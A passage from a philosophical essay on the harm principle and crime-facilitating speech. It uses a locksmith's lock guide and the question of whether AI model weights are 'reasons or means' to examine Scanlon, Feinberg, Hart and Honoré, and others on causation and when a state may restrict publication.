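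Sometimes another person can vouch for a claim, so that the dangerous details supporting it don't have to be published. In 1979, the American magazine *The Progressive* wanted to publish an article on how hydrogen bombs work, partly to show that secrecy was not protecting anyone. The legal scholar James Ferguson later suggested that the Secretary of Energy could have made the same point by swearing that the design was accurate. Volokh doubts that a government would often be willing to help its critics in this way. With software, researchers can often report a flaw privately to the manufacturer and go public if the manufacturer does nothing.

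Volokh proposes that American constitutional law should protect crime-facilitating speech with three exceptions. The first is for speech to one person or a small group, when the speaker knows they are likely to use it for crime. The second is for the few classes of speech with almost no noncriminal value. The third is for speech that could lead to a catastrophe comparable to a nuclear attack or an epidemic, even if it has lawful uses. The lock guide would stay in print, while instructions for making nerve gas in a kitchen would probably fall under the third exception. The second exception resembles Mill's view that a poison used only for murder could be banned, and it would apply just as rarely. Volokh notes that about 13,000 people bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and he suspects that very few of them were killers. Many were probably curious, or enjoyed imagining themselves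 as mercenaries.

### What survived Scanlon's change of mind

In *Freedom of Expression and Categories of Expression* (1979), Scanlon abandoned the Millian Principle as the basis of a theory of free speech. In his 2011 comment, he explained that the principle was too restrictive because it would undermine legitimate justifications for laws against false advertising. Such laws protect people from false beliefs and from what they do as a result, which are the harms a government must ignore under the principle's two clauses. He had also come to think it was a mistake to base such a limit on a general idea of autonomy.

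In *Expression, Tolerance, and Autonomy*, Peter Godfrey-Smith (2026) quotes a more basic question from the 1979 paper about why anyone should "bear unlimited costs to allow expression to flourish" just because they are of these particular kinds. If a religious tract would start a civil war, it isn't obvious that a government should disregard the deaths because the killers found the tract convincing. Even Scanlon's 1972 theory may not have been so rigid. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, he allowed that something else might in some circumstances outweigh the value of having a just state.

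Scanlon replaced the principle with an account of people's interests in expression as speakers, as audiences, and as bystanders affected by others' speech. These interests vary with the subject of the speech, and so does the danger of letting officials regulate it. He thought governments could be trusted more to regulate false advertising than false political claims, because advertising has reasonably clear standards of truth and the government is less partisan about which firm wins.

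These objections don't strengthen the inventor's case for publishing. Scanlon had decided that his principle protected persuasion too much, but he didn't retract the view that a government may count the harm people do with a recipe as a reason to restrict it. On his later account, bystanders have an obvious interest in not being gassed, and it's hard to think of an equally strong interest an audience could have in the recipe. The account can offer security researchers more protection, because it treats the public's interest in knowing about a flaw as a reason to let them publish.

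The distinction between reasons and means is therefore still a guide to how much protection speech needs, though no longer a strict limit on what a government may consider. Arguments need more protection than recipes because people can answer an argument, and because governments are often tempted to suppress arguments against themselves. Governments usually have less of this temptation with recipes, except when a recipe exposes an official failure, such as a flaw in airport security.

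Godfrey-Smith thinks Scanlon gave up too much. He defends a "lighter" version of the 1972 argument, which keeps the special status of making up one's own mind but drops Scanlon's Kantian theory of agency. He applies it to institutional rules and social norms as well as laws, which brings it closer to Mill's worry about public opinion. He handles false advertising by treating commercial speech as a special context with a heavier burden of honesty.

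Godfrey-Smith concedes that his version is harder to protect from case-by-case weighing than Scanlon's. He values open discussion largely because it helps people form beliefs, and a means to an end can fail in particular circumstances. His instinct, which he admits is a matter of temperament, is to resist weighing as far as possible, partly because he doesn't much trust the people who would do it.

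He is mainly interested in political debate, so he discusses the nerve gas only in a note. There he remarks that Scanlon worded his principle to leave technical means unprotected, and finds it notable that Scanlon "had to engage in some footwork" to do this. His suspicion of this wording is only partly fair. People don't need the recipe to decide whether gassing people is wrong, so the argument from autonomy gives a real reason to treat the recipe differently from the tract. The argument is less convincing for the dummy fingers, because people need the details to decide whether to trust the scanner.

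### Are model weights reasons or means?

Releasing a model's weights gives whoever downloads them the ability to write programs, translate documents or get answers to questions about chemistry, without giving them an argument for doing anything. A capable model may help someone who has already decided to attack a hospital's computers. In Scanlon's terms, a developer who releases weights is mainly supplying means, so a government may count such an attack as a reason for restricting the release.

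American lawyers have reached a similar view of the file while asking whether the First Amendment, which guarantees free speech, covers it. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that people use source code to express ideas to each other, whereas weights function primarily as instructions for machines. According to Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, no human writes the weights or can read them, and leading experts needed months to begin working out what goes on inside a medium-sized model. By that standard, the inventor's leaflet is more expressive than the weights because people can read it.

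But once somebody runs the model, it will produce arguments as readily as instructions. A user can ask for the best case against income tax and get a good answer. In *AI + 1A*, a paper for the advocacy group TechFreedom, Bartholdi (2026) argues that Americans have a right to encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves, and that this right protects AI models' output. In the *Washington University Law Review*, the legal scholar Peter Salib argues instead that this output is not anyone's protected speech, because a model can generate opinions that neither its makers nor its users ever conceived or endorsed. But he accepts that the First Amendment gives some weaker protection to listening and to the tools people use for speaking.

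Scanlon's 1972 argument is closer to Bartholdi's on this point. Scanlon's principle applies to acts by which someone intends to convey a proposition or an attitude, and a developer who uploads a model file may not intend to convey anything. But the argument behind the principle concerns the audience's freedom to judge, and people can judge an argument against income tax even if no human wrote it. A state that blocked the model because it might convince citizens would be controlling their sources of information in the way that Scanlon thought no autonomous person could accept.

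His distinction would therefore rule out banning a model because it argues well for anarchism or because its users might form false beliefs about history. It would also rule out a law requiring developers to train their models to avoid a heresy. It would not rule out restricting a model because it can guide a beginner through making nerve gas or find a way into a hospital's network, provided that the benefits justified the burden on everyone else.

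Fraud is an awkward case. A model gives a swindler the means to write convincing lies, but his victim hands over her savings because the lies convince her it's a good idea. Under the Millian Principle, a government must ignore harm that comes about in this way. This is the false-advertising problem again, and it's a good reason to prefer Scanlon's later view, on which a government can count the victim's interest in not being deceived.

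Releasing a model's weights also puts the arguments for anarchism and the instructions for making nerve gas in one file, so a government that bans the file because of the instructions also stops the arguments. It could even cite the nerve gas when it really objects to the anarchism. The Millian Principle rules out banning the file for its anarchism, but it doesn't help anyone detect that motive. Critics could check whether the government had left alone equally capable models whose political output it liked, and ask whether it would accept a version of the model that could produce the arguments but not the instructions.

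## Does the misuser's free choice mean that the publisher did not cause the harm?

The locksmith whose guide helped a burglar into a house can argue, without appealing to free speech, that only the burglar caused the harm. If a free decision to commit a crime means that no one who acted earlier caused the resulting harm, then the locksmith caused none, and the narrow version of the harm principle gives no ground for restricting him. The Oxford legal theorists H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré gave this idea its best-known defense in *Causation in the Law* (1959).

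Suppose the guide shows how to open a common lock with a cheap tool. A burglar reads it, chooses a house, opens the door in two minutes and steals the householder's jewelry. He could not have opened the lock without the guide, and he would have stayed at home if he hadn't read it. Nobody threatened him, he was sober, and he knew what he was doing.

### Conditions and causes

Lawyers would call the guide a but-for condition of the burglary, since the burglary would not have happened without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the law* recommends the but-for test mainly for eliminating possible causes. The test is much worse at identifying who is responsible, because far too many things meet it. If a doctor fails to prescribe an effective contraceptive and the resulting child grows up to murder someone, the murder would not have happened without the doctor's mistake,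 but nobody holds the doctor responsible for it. The same is true of a waiter who lays the table when a diner picks up the knife and stabs somebody, an example from MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 12 Hart and Honoré, selections from Causation in the Law*.

Hart and Honoré used two contrasts to separate causes from mere conditions. The first is between what is normal in a situation and what is abnormal. A movie house always contains oxygen, so the oxygen is a mere condition of a fire there, but oxygen that leaks into a laboratory designed to exclude it can be the cause of a fire. The second contrast is between free, deliberate human acts and everything else. When someone acts voluntarily to bring about the harm that follows, we usually call that act the cause and trace the harm back no further.

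Suppose a camper's fire spreads on the wind and burns down a forest. We say the camper caused the damage, even though the wind spread the fire. But if a stranger pours gasoline on the flames, and the forest would have survived otherwise, we say the stranger caused it. Hart and Honoré thought a coincidence could also break the causal chain. If one man knocks another down and a falling tree happens to kill the second man where he lies, the first man caused the bruises but not the death.

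The intervening act has to be fully voluntary, so it doesn't count if the second person lacked control of his muscles, didn't know what he was doing, acted under duress, or had no fair choice because of a predicament the first person created. In the book's second edition, the barrier is the "free, deliberate and informed intervention" of someone who isn't acting in concert with the first person and who intends the harm or recklessly risks it. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, relied on this passage in *Kennedy (No 2)* when it cleared a man of manslaughter after he supplied heroin to someone who injected it and died.

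The burglar meets every part of this description, so on Hart and Honoré's view, the locksmith supplied a condition of the burglary and the burglar caused it.

### When the chain holds anyway

Hart and Honoré wrote that a voluntary act "normally" has this effect, and they allowed exceptions. One covers people who provide an opportunity that others are known to exploit often. If someone leaves a car unlocked in an area full of car thieves and it is stolen, the theft is a consequence of leaving it unlocked, even though the thief acted freely. The exception is easiest to accept when a person had a duty to guard against the act that occurred. A night watchman who leaves the warehouse gate open can't excuse himself by saying that the thieves chose to walk in, because the owner was paying him to keep thieves out.

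The locksmith is not this householder's watchman, though he would be closer to it if he had fitted her lock and promised to keep its weakness secret. Readers probably don't commonly exploit his guide, since most of them are hobbyists or people who have lost a key. But that is a question of fact, and the answer might change if the police told him that burglars across the city were using his instructions. MIT OpenCourseWare identifies a circularity in one way of deciding whether the exception applies. Courts would ask whether misuse was likely enough to make the first person negligent, but they were supposed to be asking about causation partly to find out whether he was negligent.

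Another exception covers people who give someone a reason to act, by bribing, advising or persuading him. We say that they induced or procured his act, even if he acted freely. The locksmith induced nobody, so this exception doesn't apply to him either.

Scanlon's bank robber example seems to conflict with Hart and Honoré's account. Scanlon would let the law hold someone responsible for supplying the combination to the safe, but not for arguing in favor of the robbery. Hart and Honoré would trace the robbery back to the person who argued for it, but ordinarily not to the supplier. Both theories can be right, because Hart and Honoré were describing how people trace events to their causes, while Scanlon was asking what power over speech citizens could grant a state. But Scanlon's distinction counts against a publisher of instructions and theirs counts in its favor, so the publisher shouldn't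 expect to have the protection of both.

### Is this a theory of causation?

Courts that endorse Hart and Honoré's formula don't always follow it. *Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article on English criminal cases, collects examples. The drug user in *Kennedy* was an addict craving his next dose, and many philosophers would treat taking it as a model of unfree action. In other cases, a police officer has shot at a suspect and killed the person the suspect was using as a shield. The courts treat the suspect as a cause of the death, even though the officer's shot can be voluntary enough to make him liable for negligence.

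In *Wallace*, a woman poured acid over her former lover while he slept. The attack left him disfigured and in constant pain, and he eventually asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where doctors confirmed that he was of sound mind and gave him a lethal injection. His choice was deliberate and well informed, but the Court of Appeal ruled that a jury could still find that she had caused his death if it was sure that suicide was a reasonably foreseeable result of the attack. The jury did not convict her of murder.

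Hart and Honoré can reply to *Wallace* that the attacker had created the predicament her victim was trying to escape. Cases like this do little to weaken the locksmith's defense, because he put no pressure on the burglar.

Judith Jarvis Thomson (1987) objects in *Causality and Rights* that Hart and Honoré describe when people will *say* that one thing caused another, rather than when it did. People mostly ask about causes because they want an explanation or somebody to blame, and they pass over true answers that give them neither. She also denies that a harm has only one cause. If Smith shoots Jones, the shooting, the bullet lodging in Jones's side and the hemorrhage all cause his death. So saying that the burglar caused the harm doesn't rule out that the locksmith caused it too.

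Thomson uses an example to distinguish causing an injury from wronging the person injured. A throws a brick at B and misses. The brick hits C, who is walking to a bus stop, bounces off and destroys B's eye. Thomson thinks C's walk was a cause of the injury, although C plainly infringed no right of B's. If she is right, we can admit that publishing the guide was a cause of the burglary and still dispute whether the publisher wronged the victim.

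### Feinberg's reply

Joel Feinberg argued in "Causing Voluntary Actions", an essay in his collection *Doing and Deserving* (1970), that one person can cause another's fully voluntary act. This seems contradictory only if causing someone to do something means forcing them to do it. For example, a shop that halves its prices causes people to buy, but they still choose freely.

Much like Hart and Honoré, who contrast the normal with the abnormal, Feinberg identifies a cause as whatever made the difference against a background that we could have expected anyway. But for him, that background can include other people's free choices. The more expectable a response is, voluntary or not, the less it interrupts the connection between the harm and whatever prompted the response. The unlocked car, which Hart and Honoré treated as an exception, therefore illustrates Feinberg's general rule.

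Suppose a town has twenty burglars who try doors every night and usually fail. The guide appears in June, and by August break-ins have doubled. If the police chief asks what caused the increase, the answer is the guide, because the town had the same burglars in May. A householder who asks who robbed her is asking a different question, and the answer is the burglar. Now suppose the guide appears in a village that hasn't had a break-in for ten years, and one reader uses it to commit a burglary. The surprising event there is that he turned to crime, so the guide becomes a background condition, like the hardware store that sold him the tool.

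The town's locksmith doesn't necessarily share the burglars' guilt. *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action* (Blomberg, 2023) quotes Feinberg's claim that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt". If the locksmith is to blame, it must be for a fault of his own, such as not caring who would read the guide.

Even so, the locksmith's causal role depends on his neighborhood. The two locksmiths did the same thing, but only the one surrounded by criminals caused burglaries. This is a sensible way to explain crime figures but an awkward basis for blame. *Novus Actus and Beyond* builds on Feinberg's criticism and adds other considerations, including whether the defendant intended the outcome and whether the harm came from the kind of risk that the law he broke was meant to prevent. That last test assumes a law already exists, so it can help a court but not a legislator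 who is deciding whether to ban publishing such guides.

### Why should a human choice be special?

The barrier may appeal to us partly because a harm that depends on somebody else's decision is less likely than one that doesn't. Perhaps we blame the locksmith less simply because he ran a smaller risk.

Kadish (1997), in *Reckless Complicity*, rejected the explanation that a person's intervening choice matters because it makes the harm less likely. Kadish was a leading theorist of American criminal law and had himself defended the view that voluntary acts have no causes in the sense that matters to the law. He imagined a driver who takes a car with bald tires and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter. It rains, the temperature drops, the road freezes, and the car skids into a hitchhiker. The accident required all of these events, and each made it less likely, but nobody thinks better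 of the driver for that reason. We discount the risk only when a person's decision comes in between. Kadish concluded that we simply see human actions as different from other events.

He admitted that he did not find this "convincing on a rational level" and that its origin was "a bit mysterious", though he suspected that evolution had something to do with it. He still thought that the law would lose people's acceptance if it strayed too far from how they ordinarily see things, but he was more drawn to a passage from Mill about the human duty to amend our instincts and not merely follow them. A government shouldn't let a serious decision depend on this distinction alone when one of its chief defenders has looked for its basis and not found it, even though the distinction could still be sound.

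Bazargan-Forward (2016), in *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, calls Hart and Honoré's formula the voluntary intervention principle, and borrows Samuel Scheffler's description of the thought behind it as "an intuition in search of a foundation". He thinks a person has at least some moral reason not to act if the act is necessary for a harm, the act makes the harm significantly more likely, and the person is in a position to know both, and that a person who acts anyway is at least somewhat responsible. This view avoids the dispute over what counts as a cause, so someone who believes that the locksmith caused nothing could accept it.

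Bazargan-Forward grants that the first person usually imposes the smaller risk. If publishing the guide creates a one in ten chance of an attempted burglary, and half of such attempts succeed, the locksmith imposes a risk of one in twenty and the burglar a risk of one in two. But Bazargan-Forward also accepts that the first person can impose the larger risk when the first act gives several people an opportunity to do harm. This matters for anything published to many readers. If each of five thousand readers independently has a one in a thousand chance of using the guide for a burglary, the chance that at least one will do so is over 99 percent. The locksmith can then be more likely to contribute to some burglary than an unskilled burglar is to get through a particular door.

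According to Bazargan-Forward, the second person's freedom changes how badly the *second* person behaves. He compares two careless employees of a construction company. One leaves the keys in a bulldozer, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. The other forgets to set the parking brake before a gale, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into something. Both employees may have to pay for the damage. But the vandal has also wronged the first employee, by using his mistake for an end he rejects and so making him answerable for the damage, whereas the wind has wronged nobody. The employee could only give the vandal an opportunity, and the vandal could decide whether the employee's carelessness would contribute to any damage.

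This explains why the burglar seems so much worse than the locksmith without excusing the locksmith. But Bazargan-Forward considers only acts that are wrong because they risk enabling someone else's wrongdoing. Leaving keys in a bulldozer helps only a thief, but lock guides are useful to many honest people, so we would first have to show that publishing this one was wrong.

### Degrees of contribution

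In *Against Accomplice Liability*, Alex Kaiserman rejects the idea that another person's free choice prevents a contributor from being a cause of the harm. He also opposes the legal practice of convicting one person of a crime that somebody else committed. On his alternative, causal contribution comes in degrees, and it makes no difference in itself whether a contribution leads to the harm through another agent. The locksmith is then responsible for his own contribution to the burglary, which might be large or tiny.

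One way to measure a contribution is by how much it raised the chance of the harm. If burglars can open the lock one time in ten without the guide and nine times in ten with it, the guide contributed a great deal. If they could already open it eight times in ten without the guide, it contributed little. This measure treats a free choice like any other cause. The burglar's decision to break in probably contributed more than the guide in either case, but only because the chance of this burglary was close to zero without it.

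Other philosophers doubt that there are degrees of causation to measure. Bernstein, in *Causal Proportions and Moral Responsibility*, argues that the leading theories of causation can't capture the differences in contribution that matter to moral judgment. Justice Everywhere's *Causation Doesn’t Come in Degrees* argues that the appearance of degrees is an illusion, in response to the claim that civilians are not liable to attack because they contribute so little to an unjust war. A regulator could probably accept either view, because a regulator needs to know how much a guide raises the risk of burglary, and that comes in degrees whether or not causation does.

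### Changing the locksmith's case

If a gang hands a man the guide and threatens to break his legs unless he robs the house, his act is not fully voluntary. Hart and Honoré would then trace the burglary back past him to the gang, but no further, because the gang's threat was free and deliberate. The causal chain still wouldn't reach the locksmith. It would reach him if nobody chose the harm, for instance if a confused tenant followed the guide at the wrong door and ruined a neighbor's lock. Addiction is a harder case. If the burglar steals to pay for heroin and we decide that he isn't free, the chain reaches the locksmith, even though the locksmith did nothing different. For Feinberg, desperation matters only if it makes the burglary more expectable, and on Kaiserman's view it may reduce the burglar's blame without changing the locksmith's contribution.

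Hart and Honoré didn't think foresight could be the general test of what someone caused. Smoking caused cancers long before anybody had reason to suspect it. So even if the police warn the locksmith that his guide may be misused, the warning doesn't by itself restore the causal link between the guide and the harm, unless misuse has become common enough for their exception to apply. Kadish's closest example is an employee, ill in bed, who gives a career burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers, knowing that he may well come back for the cash. Kadish thought it defensible in principle to punish this kind of recklessness, though he opposed a general law because America already overuses criminal punishment. A locksmith who knows only that some stranger might misuse his guide is much less reckless than the employee.

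Some courts now give more weight to whether the harm was foreseeable than to whether another person's free choice broke the chain of causation. Abrams (2023), in *Relative Proximity and Proximate Causation*, describes a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that let users share how fast they were traveling. A driver using it at 107 miles an hour hit another car and severely injured a man, who sued the company. The trial court dismissed his claim, partly because the driver had broken the law and ignored a warning in the app. The Georgia Supreme Court sent the case back to be decided on whether the design was unreasonable and the harm foreseeable. However, the company's defense was weaker than the locksmith's, because the driver wanted a picture and did not mean to injure anyone.

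Abrams defends the older idea that a chain of causation can be broken. He recommends working backward from the injury and stopping once a nearer cause bears the responsibility. On this view, a burgled householder should hold the burglar responsible, and consider the locksmith only if there is a reason not to stop at the burglar.

Finally, if ten other websites carry the same instructions, the burglar would have got in without this locksmith's guide, so by the but-for test the locksmith did not cause the burglary. The same is true of each of the other ten publishers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the standard problem of two hunters who fire at the same moment and each inflict a fatal wound. Neither shot was necessary for the death, yet both hunters should answer for it. Hart and Honoré dealt with such cases by asking whether an act was a necessary part of some set of conditions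 that was enough to produce the harm. Of the eleven guides, only the one the burglar used can pass this test. A regulator would care more that removing one guide leaves the others online.

### What this means for the harm principle

If the burglar's free choice doesn't break the causal chain, the locksmith caused the burglary and comes within even the narrow version of the harm principle, but so do many other people. Katz (1994), in *Proximate Cause in Michael Moore's Act and Crime*, recounts a detective's advice to put a large dog bowl marked "Killer" outside the back door, so that burglars will choose the apartment across the porch. Katz thinks someone who does this causes harm to the neighbor in the full legal sense but is guilty of nothing. Mill would have agreed that causing harm isn't enough to justify interference, since he thought society shouldn't interfere with people who win competitive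 examinations, even though the losers are harmed.

If Feinberg and Thomson are right about causes, the narrow version excludes much less than it seemed to, since it excludes neither the tool shop nor the owner of the dog bowl. Anyone who wants to restrict the locksmith but not these two needs a further reason why he can fairly be held responsible for this harm. Feinberg tried to provide one in his later book *Harm to Others*.

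Suppose instead that Hart and Honoré are right and the misuser's free choice breaks the causal chain. On the narrow version, the state can't restrict the locksmith on the ground that he harms people. On the broad version, it can still count the burglaries a restriction would prevent as a reason to impose one. The law already imposes duties without this kind of causal link. It punishes people for unlawfully possessing guns that have hurt nobody, and makes employers pay for harm their employees cause. Mill's register of poison sales likewise put a duty on shopkeepers without accusing them of murder.

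The argument that a free choice breaks the causal chain is also much weaker when the harm lies in the future. Hart and Honoré, like Abrams, start from an injury and look back for someone to hold responsible. Before the burglary there is no injury to trace. Suppose the locksmith is about to post his guide when the police learn that a gang is waiting for it, and the manufacturer needs two days to warn its customers. If he posts it anyway, the gang's free choice may be an excellent reason not to send him to prison for burglary, but it does not protect the householders during those two days. The reason for asking him to wait is to protect them, and it applies whoever would be to blame for a burglary.

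## What does Feinberg's version of the principle say about helping others do harm?

Joel Feinberg's *Harm to Others* (1984) is the most detailed modern statement of the harm principle. It is the first of the four volumes of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law*, a work about what a legislature may make a crime. Feinberg therefore mostly considers whether to restrict conduct before it leads to harm, as the police do when they want the locksmith to wait two more days before posting his guide. He less often considers who caused a harm that has already happened, as a judge does in a burglary case.

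Mill thought preventing harm to others was the only good ground for coercing a competent adult. Feinberg claimed less for the principle. In the synopsis in a later volume, *Harm to Self* (1986), he wrote that the need to prevent harm to people other than the actor is always a relevant reason for a criminal law, though other reasons may outweigh it. He thought preventing some kinds of offense could also be a reason. He argued against counting the protection of adults from themselves or the enforcement of morality for its own sake as reasons, though many people accept both.

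### Harm as a wrongful setback

Feinberg distinguished two ordinary senses of "harm". In the first, harming someone means setting back his interests. In the second, it means wronging him, which for Feinberg means violating his rights. Under the principle, only something that is harm in both senses counts as harm.

Feinberg explained in an earlier essay, *Harm and Self-Interest*, that a person has an interest in something when he stands to gain or lose by what becomes of it. Everyone has welfare interests, such as health and enough money to live on, because people need these whatever else they want. They also have what Feinberg called ulterior interests in their long-range goals, such as raising a family or writing a book. Wanting something isn't enough to give a person an interest in it. Most football fans who haven't placed a bet have no interest in their team's winning, however badly they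 want it to win.

This restriction matters because a looser definition would make nearly everything harmful. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that to harm someone is to frustrate his desires. C. L. Ten points out in his chapter on harm, which The Victorian Web reproduces as *Harm as the Non-Fulfilment of Desire*, that a Jew going about his daily business would then be harming any fanatical Nazi who wanted him dead. A publisher would likewise harm every reader who wished her book did not exist. She doesn't harm them under Feinberg's definition, because such readers usually have no stake in whether the book exists and no right to have it disappear.

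The second half of the definition excludes setbacks that wrong nobody. A boxer who agreed to the fight is not wronged by his bruises. Cohen (2018), in *Harm*, quotes Feinberg's remark that someone who can be "blown over by a sneeze" can't demand that the government stop other people's normally harmless activities. The fall sets back that person's interests, but the person who sneezed did not wrong them.

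The householder's loss of her jewelry meets both tests, because she is worse off and the burglar violated her rights. The burglar's conduct is enough to make her loss wrongful, so the burglary is a harm in Feinberg's sense whether or not the locksmith did anything wrong. It also doesn't matter how long the guide had been online. Feinberg thought that someone could harm a person not yet conceived, by deliberately or negligently starting a chain of events that he might have known would injure somebody years later. Ten's Mill lets society suppress an opinion only when the harm is immediate, but Feinberg's definition doesn't require harm to be immediate.

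### Who has to do the harm?

According to Feinberg's full formula in *Harm to Others*, it is always a good reason for a criminal law that the law would be effective in preventing harm to "persons other than the actor" and that no other means would be equally effective without sacrificing more of other values. The actor is the person whom the law would prohibit from acting.

Suppose a legislature is considering a ban on lock guides. The ban would restrict the locksmith to protect someone else, the householder. If it would reduce burglaries, and no less restrictive measure would work as well, Feinberg's formula gives the legislature a reason to enact it. The formula doesn't require the locksmith to be the one who does the harm.

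This is the broad version of the harm principle, which lets society restrict one person to prevent harm by anybody. The narrow version lets it restrict only those who do harm themselves. Duff and Marshall (2014), in *'Remote Harms' and the Two Harm Principles*, complain that legal theorists usually fail to distinguish the two. They define them as two reasons for making conduct a crime. One is that the conduct wrongfully causes or risks harm to others, and the other is that criminalizing it would efficiently prevent harm to others. The two often coincide, since the obvious way to prevent assaults is to forbid people to assault each other. They differ when a law restricts one person because of what another may do.

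Philosophers first argued about this as a question about Mill. D. G. Brown thought Mill's principle was the narrow version, and that some of Mill's own examples, such as the duty to rescue, didn't fit it. Ten illustrates the difficulty with a man who is drowning because a third party pushed him into the water. We can attribute the drowning to the person who pushed him, but not to a passer-by who does nothing.

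David Lyons replied to Brown in "Liberty and Harm to Others" (1979). He thought Mill's principle was about preventing harm, so society could require people to rescue others, give evidence or share in the common defense even if refusing would not cause harm. Ten agrees that Mill needs the broad version for these cases.

H. J. McCloskey thought this threatened Mill's distinction between conduct that concerns only oneself and conduct that concerns others. A passer-by who is fishing might ignore the drowning man because the fish are biting. If society can interfere even with something as private as fishing, McCloskey argued, Mill has lost his distinction. Ten answers that Mill needs to distinguish between reasons for interfering instead. Society may interrupt the fishing so that the passer-by can save a life, but it can't prohibit fishing because people disapprove of it.

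If the police ask the locksmith to wait two days while the manufacturer warns its customers, he is in much the same position as the fisherman. The police have nothing against lock guides, and he can post his as soon as the danger has passed. A permanent ban might still be meant to prevent burglaries, but that reason would have to be much stronger because he could never resume what he was doing.

In *Harm Principles* (2014), James Edwards distinguishes several principles called the harm principle and argues that a person who accepts one of them can consistently accept others, along with further limits on the law. For instance, a legislator could insist that a criminal law must prevent harm and also punish only people who have done something wrong. Duff and Marshall also decline to argue for one harm principle over the other.

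Feinberg seems to have drawn on both versions. He defended laws that require easy rescues and concluded that they were consistent with the harm principle, "partly" because failing to act can itself cause harm. He would not have needed that argument if he had relied wholly on the broad wording of his formula, because a rescue law plainly prevents harm to someone other than the person it compels. Cohen, who builds on Feinberg's work, adopts the narrow version outright, allowing people to interfere with someone only if that person is doing harm, is about to do it or has already done it.

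The choice between the narrow and broad versions largely determines how a publisher can argue against being restricted. Under the narrow version, the locksmith can show that a restriction is unjustified by showing that he isn't the one doing the harm. Under the broad version, he can only argue that the reason for restricting him is weak or that the restriction's drawbacks are too great.

### Could the locksmith be harming the householder?

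The narrow version protects the locksmith less if Feinberg was right that one person can cause another's voluntary act. The legislature would still have to show that the locksmith *harmed* someone. Feinberg set out conditions for this in a later essay, which Stephen Perry (2003) examines in *Harm, History, and Counterfactuals*. The locksmith must have caused an adverse effect on the householder's interests and violated her right. He must have intended such an effect, or been reckless or negligent about it, and have no excuse or justification. She must also be worse off than if he had not acted as he did.

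Perry thinks the definition of harm shouldn't require fault. If a person's act damages someone's interests, he writes, she has harmed them, and whether she was at fault bears on whether to blame her or make her pay. A perfectly careful publisher can therefore harm people in Perry's sense, but only a careless, reckless or malicious one can in Feinberg's. So on the narrow version, someone who follows Feinberg has to find out whether the locksmith was at fault before saying that he harmed anybody.

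The last condition causes trouble when the same harm would have happened anyway. In an American case from 1927, two fires merged and burned down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Whoever started one fire left the owner no worse off than the other fire would have, so by Feinberg's test that person apparently did not harm the owner. Feinberg knew his test could give odd results. In one of his examples, a gang kidnaps a woman who would have won a million dollars in a beauty contest, but a second gang would have kidnapped her if the first had not. He thought the first gang obviously harmed her.

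His solution was that the first wrongdoer harms the victim because she is worse off between the first wrong and the one that would have followed. Perry objects that if the test is about what would otherwise have happened, there is no reason to stop the comparison partway. He also doubts that the contestant was worse off during that interval, since the second gang would soon have seized her anyway. He prefers to compare the victim's condition with what it was before the act.

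Suppose the locksmith posts his guide in June, and a rival would have posted the same instructions in August. A woman whose house was burgled in July is worse off than she would have been without the June guide, at least until August. On Feinberg's solution, that means the locksmith harmed her, if he meets the other conditions. But if the rival's guide was already online in May, there may be no period when she is worse off because of the June guide. On Perry's test, the date of the rival's guide doesn't matter, because she had her jewelry before the burglary and doesn't have it now.

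A legislator who accepts the broad version only needs to know whether removing the June guide would reduce burglaries, so she doesn't have to settle this dispute.

### Would the broad version let the state restrict almost anything?

Critics often object that the harm principle covers too much. Edwards examines this objection, along with another that the principle lets lawmakers treat people as mere means to their ends. Both objections are most worrying for the broad version, because it allows the state to burden someone who has harmed nobody.

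In *The Moral Limits of Criminalizing Remote Harms*, Dennis Baker discusses a real example, the punishment of beggars based on the "broken windows" theory of crime. The theory holds that small signs of disorder in a neighborhood lead to worse offenses. A beggar who sits quietly on the pavement supposedly signals to criminals that nobody is policing the street, so a city that accepts the theory may punish him to deter robbers he has never met. Baker opposes such laws and uses the legal rules on accomplices to limit when the state may punish someone for influencing another person's crime.

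Ten considers an even more extreme case, the philosopher John Harris's "survival lottery". Two patients will die without organ transplants, and one healthy person could supply organs for both. The state picks a donor at random and kills him. This prevents more deaths than it causes, and it doesn't single anyone out for being disliked.

Under Feinberg's formula, a ban on begging has to prevent robberies, so a city that hasn't shown that beggars attract robbers doesn't yet have a reason to ban begging. Even if beggars do attract robbers, the city has to consider whether better street lighting or more patrols would work as well without greater drawbacks. It also has to weigh the beggars' loss of liberty against the robberies, because Feinberg counts liberty as an interest.

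Ten suggests a further limit, based on Mill's examples of preventing harm. In each, the harm is grave, and the person whom society compels to help gives up little and can soon return to his own affairs. Mill also wrote that people should share the sacrifices of protecting one another on "some equitable principle", which he never spelled out. Ten thinks Mill meant that nobody should have to bear a greater loss than each beneficiary avoids. Schemes like the lottery can fail this test, because the person sacrificed can suffer a worse harm than each beneficiary avoids. Requiring a locksmith to leave one diagram out of his guide would probably pass, since the diagram matters less to him than a burglary does to the householder.

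In *'Abstract Endangerment', Two Harm Principles, and Two Routes to Criminalisation* (2015), Duff and Marshall limit the broad version by treating it as a principle of regulation. It gives the state reason to regulate conduct if this would prevent harm efficiently without placing undue burdens on the people regulated. To punish someone for breaking the regulation, the state must also show that breaking it is wrong. For example, a driver who does 80 on an empty road at dawn may endanger nobody, so the narrow version has trouble explaining a speeding fine. But the speed limit prevents deaths and burdens drivers little, and it's plausible that drivers wrong one another by exempting themselves from it.

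Mill's register of poison sales works in the same way, since the state would punish a shopkeeper only for refusing to keep the register. A rule requiring locksmiths to send lock guides to the manufacturer a month before publication could be justified without claiming that locksmiths are burglars' accomplices. However, a complete ban on lock guides can't be justified this way merely by calling it a regulation, because whether a burden is undue depends on how much the rule restricts people.

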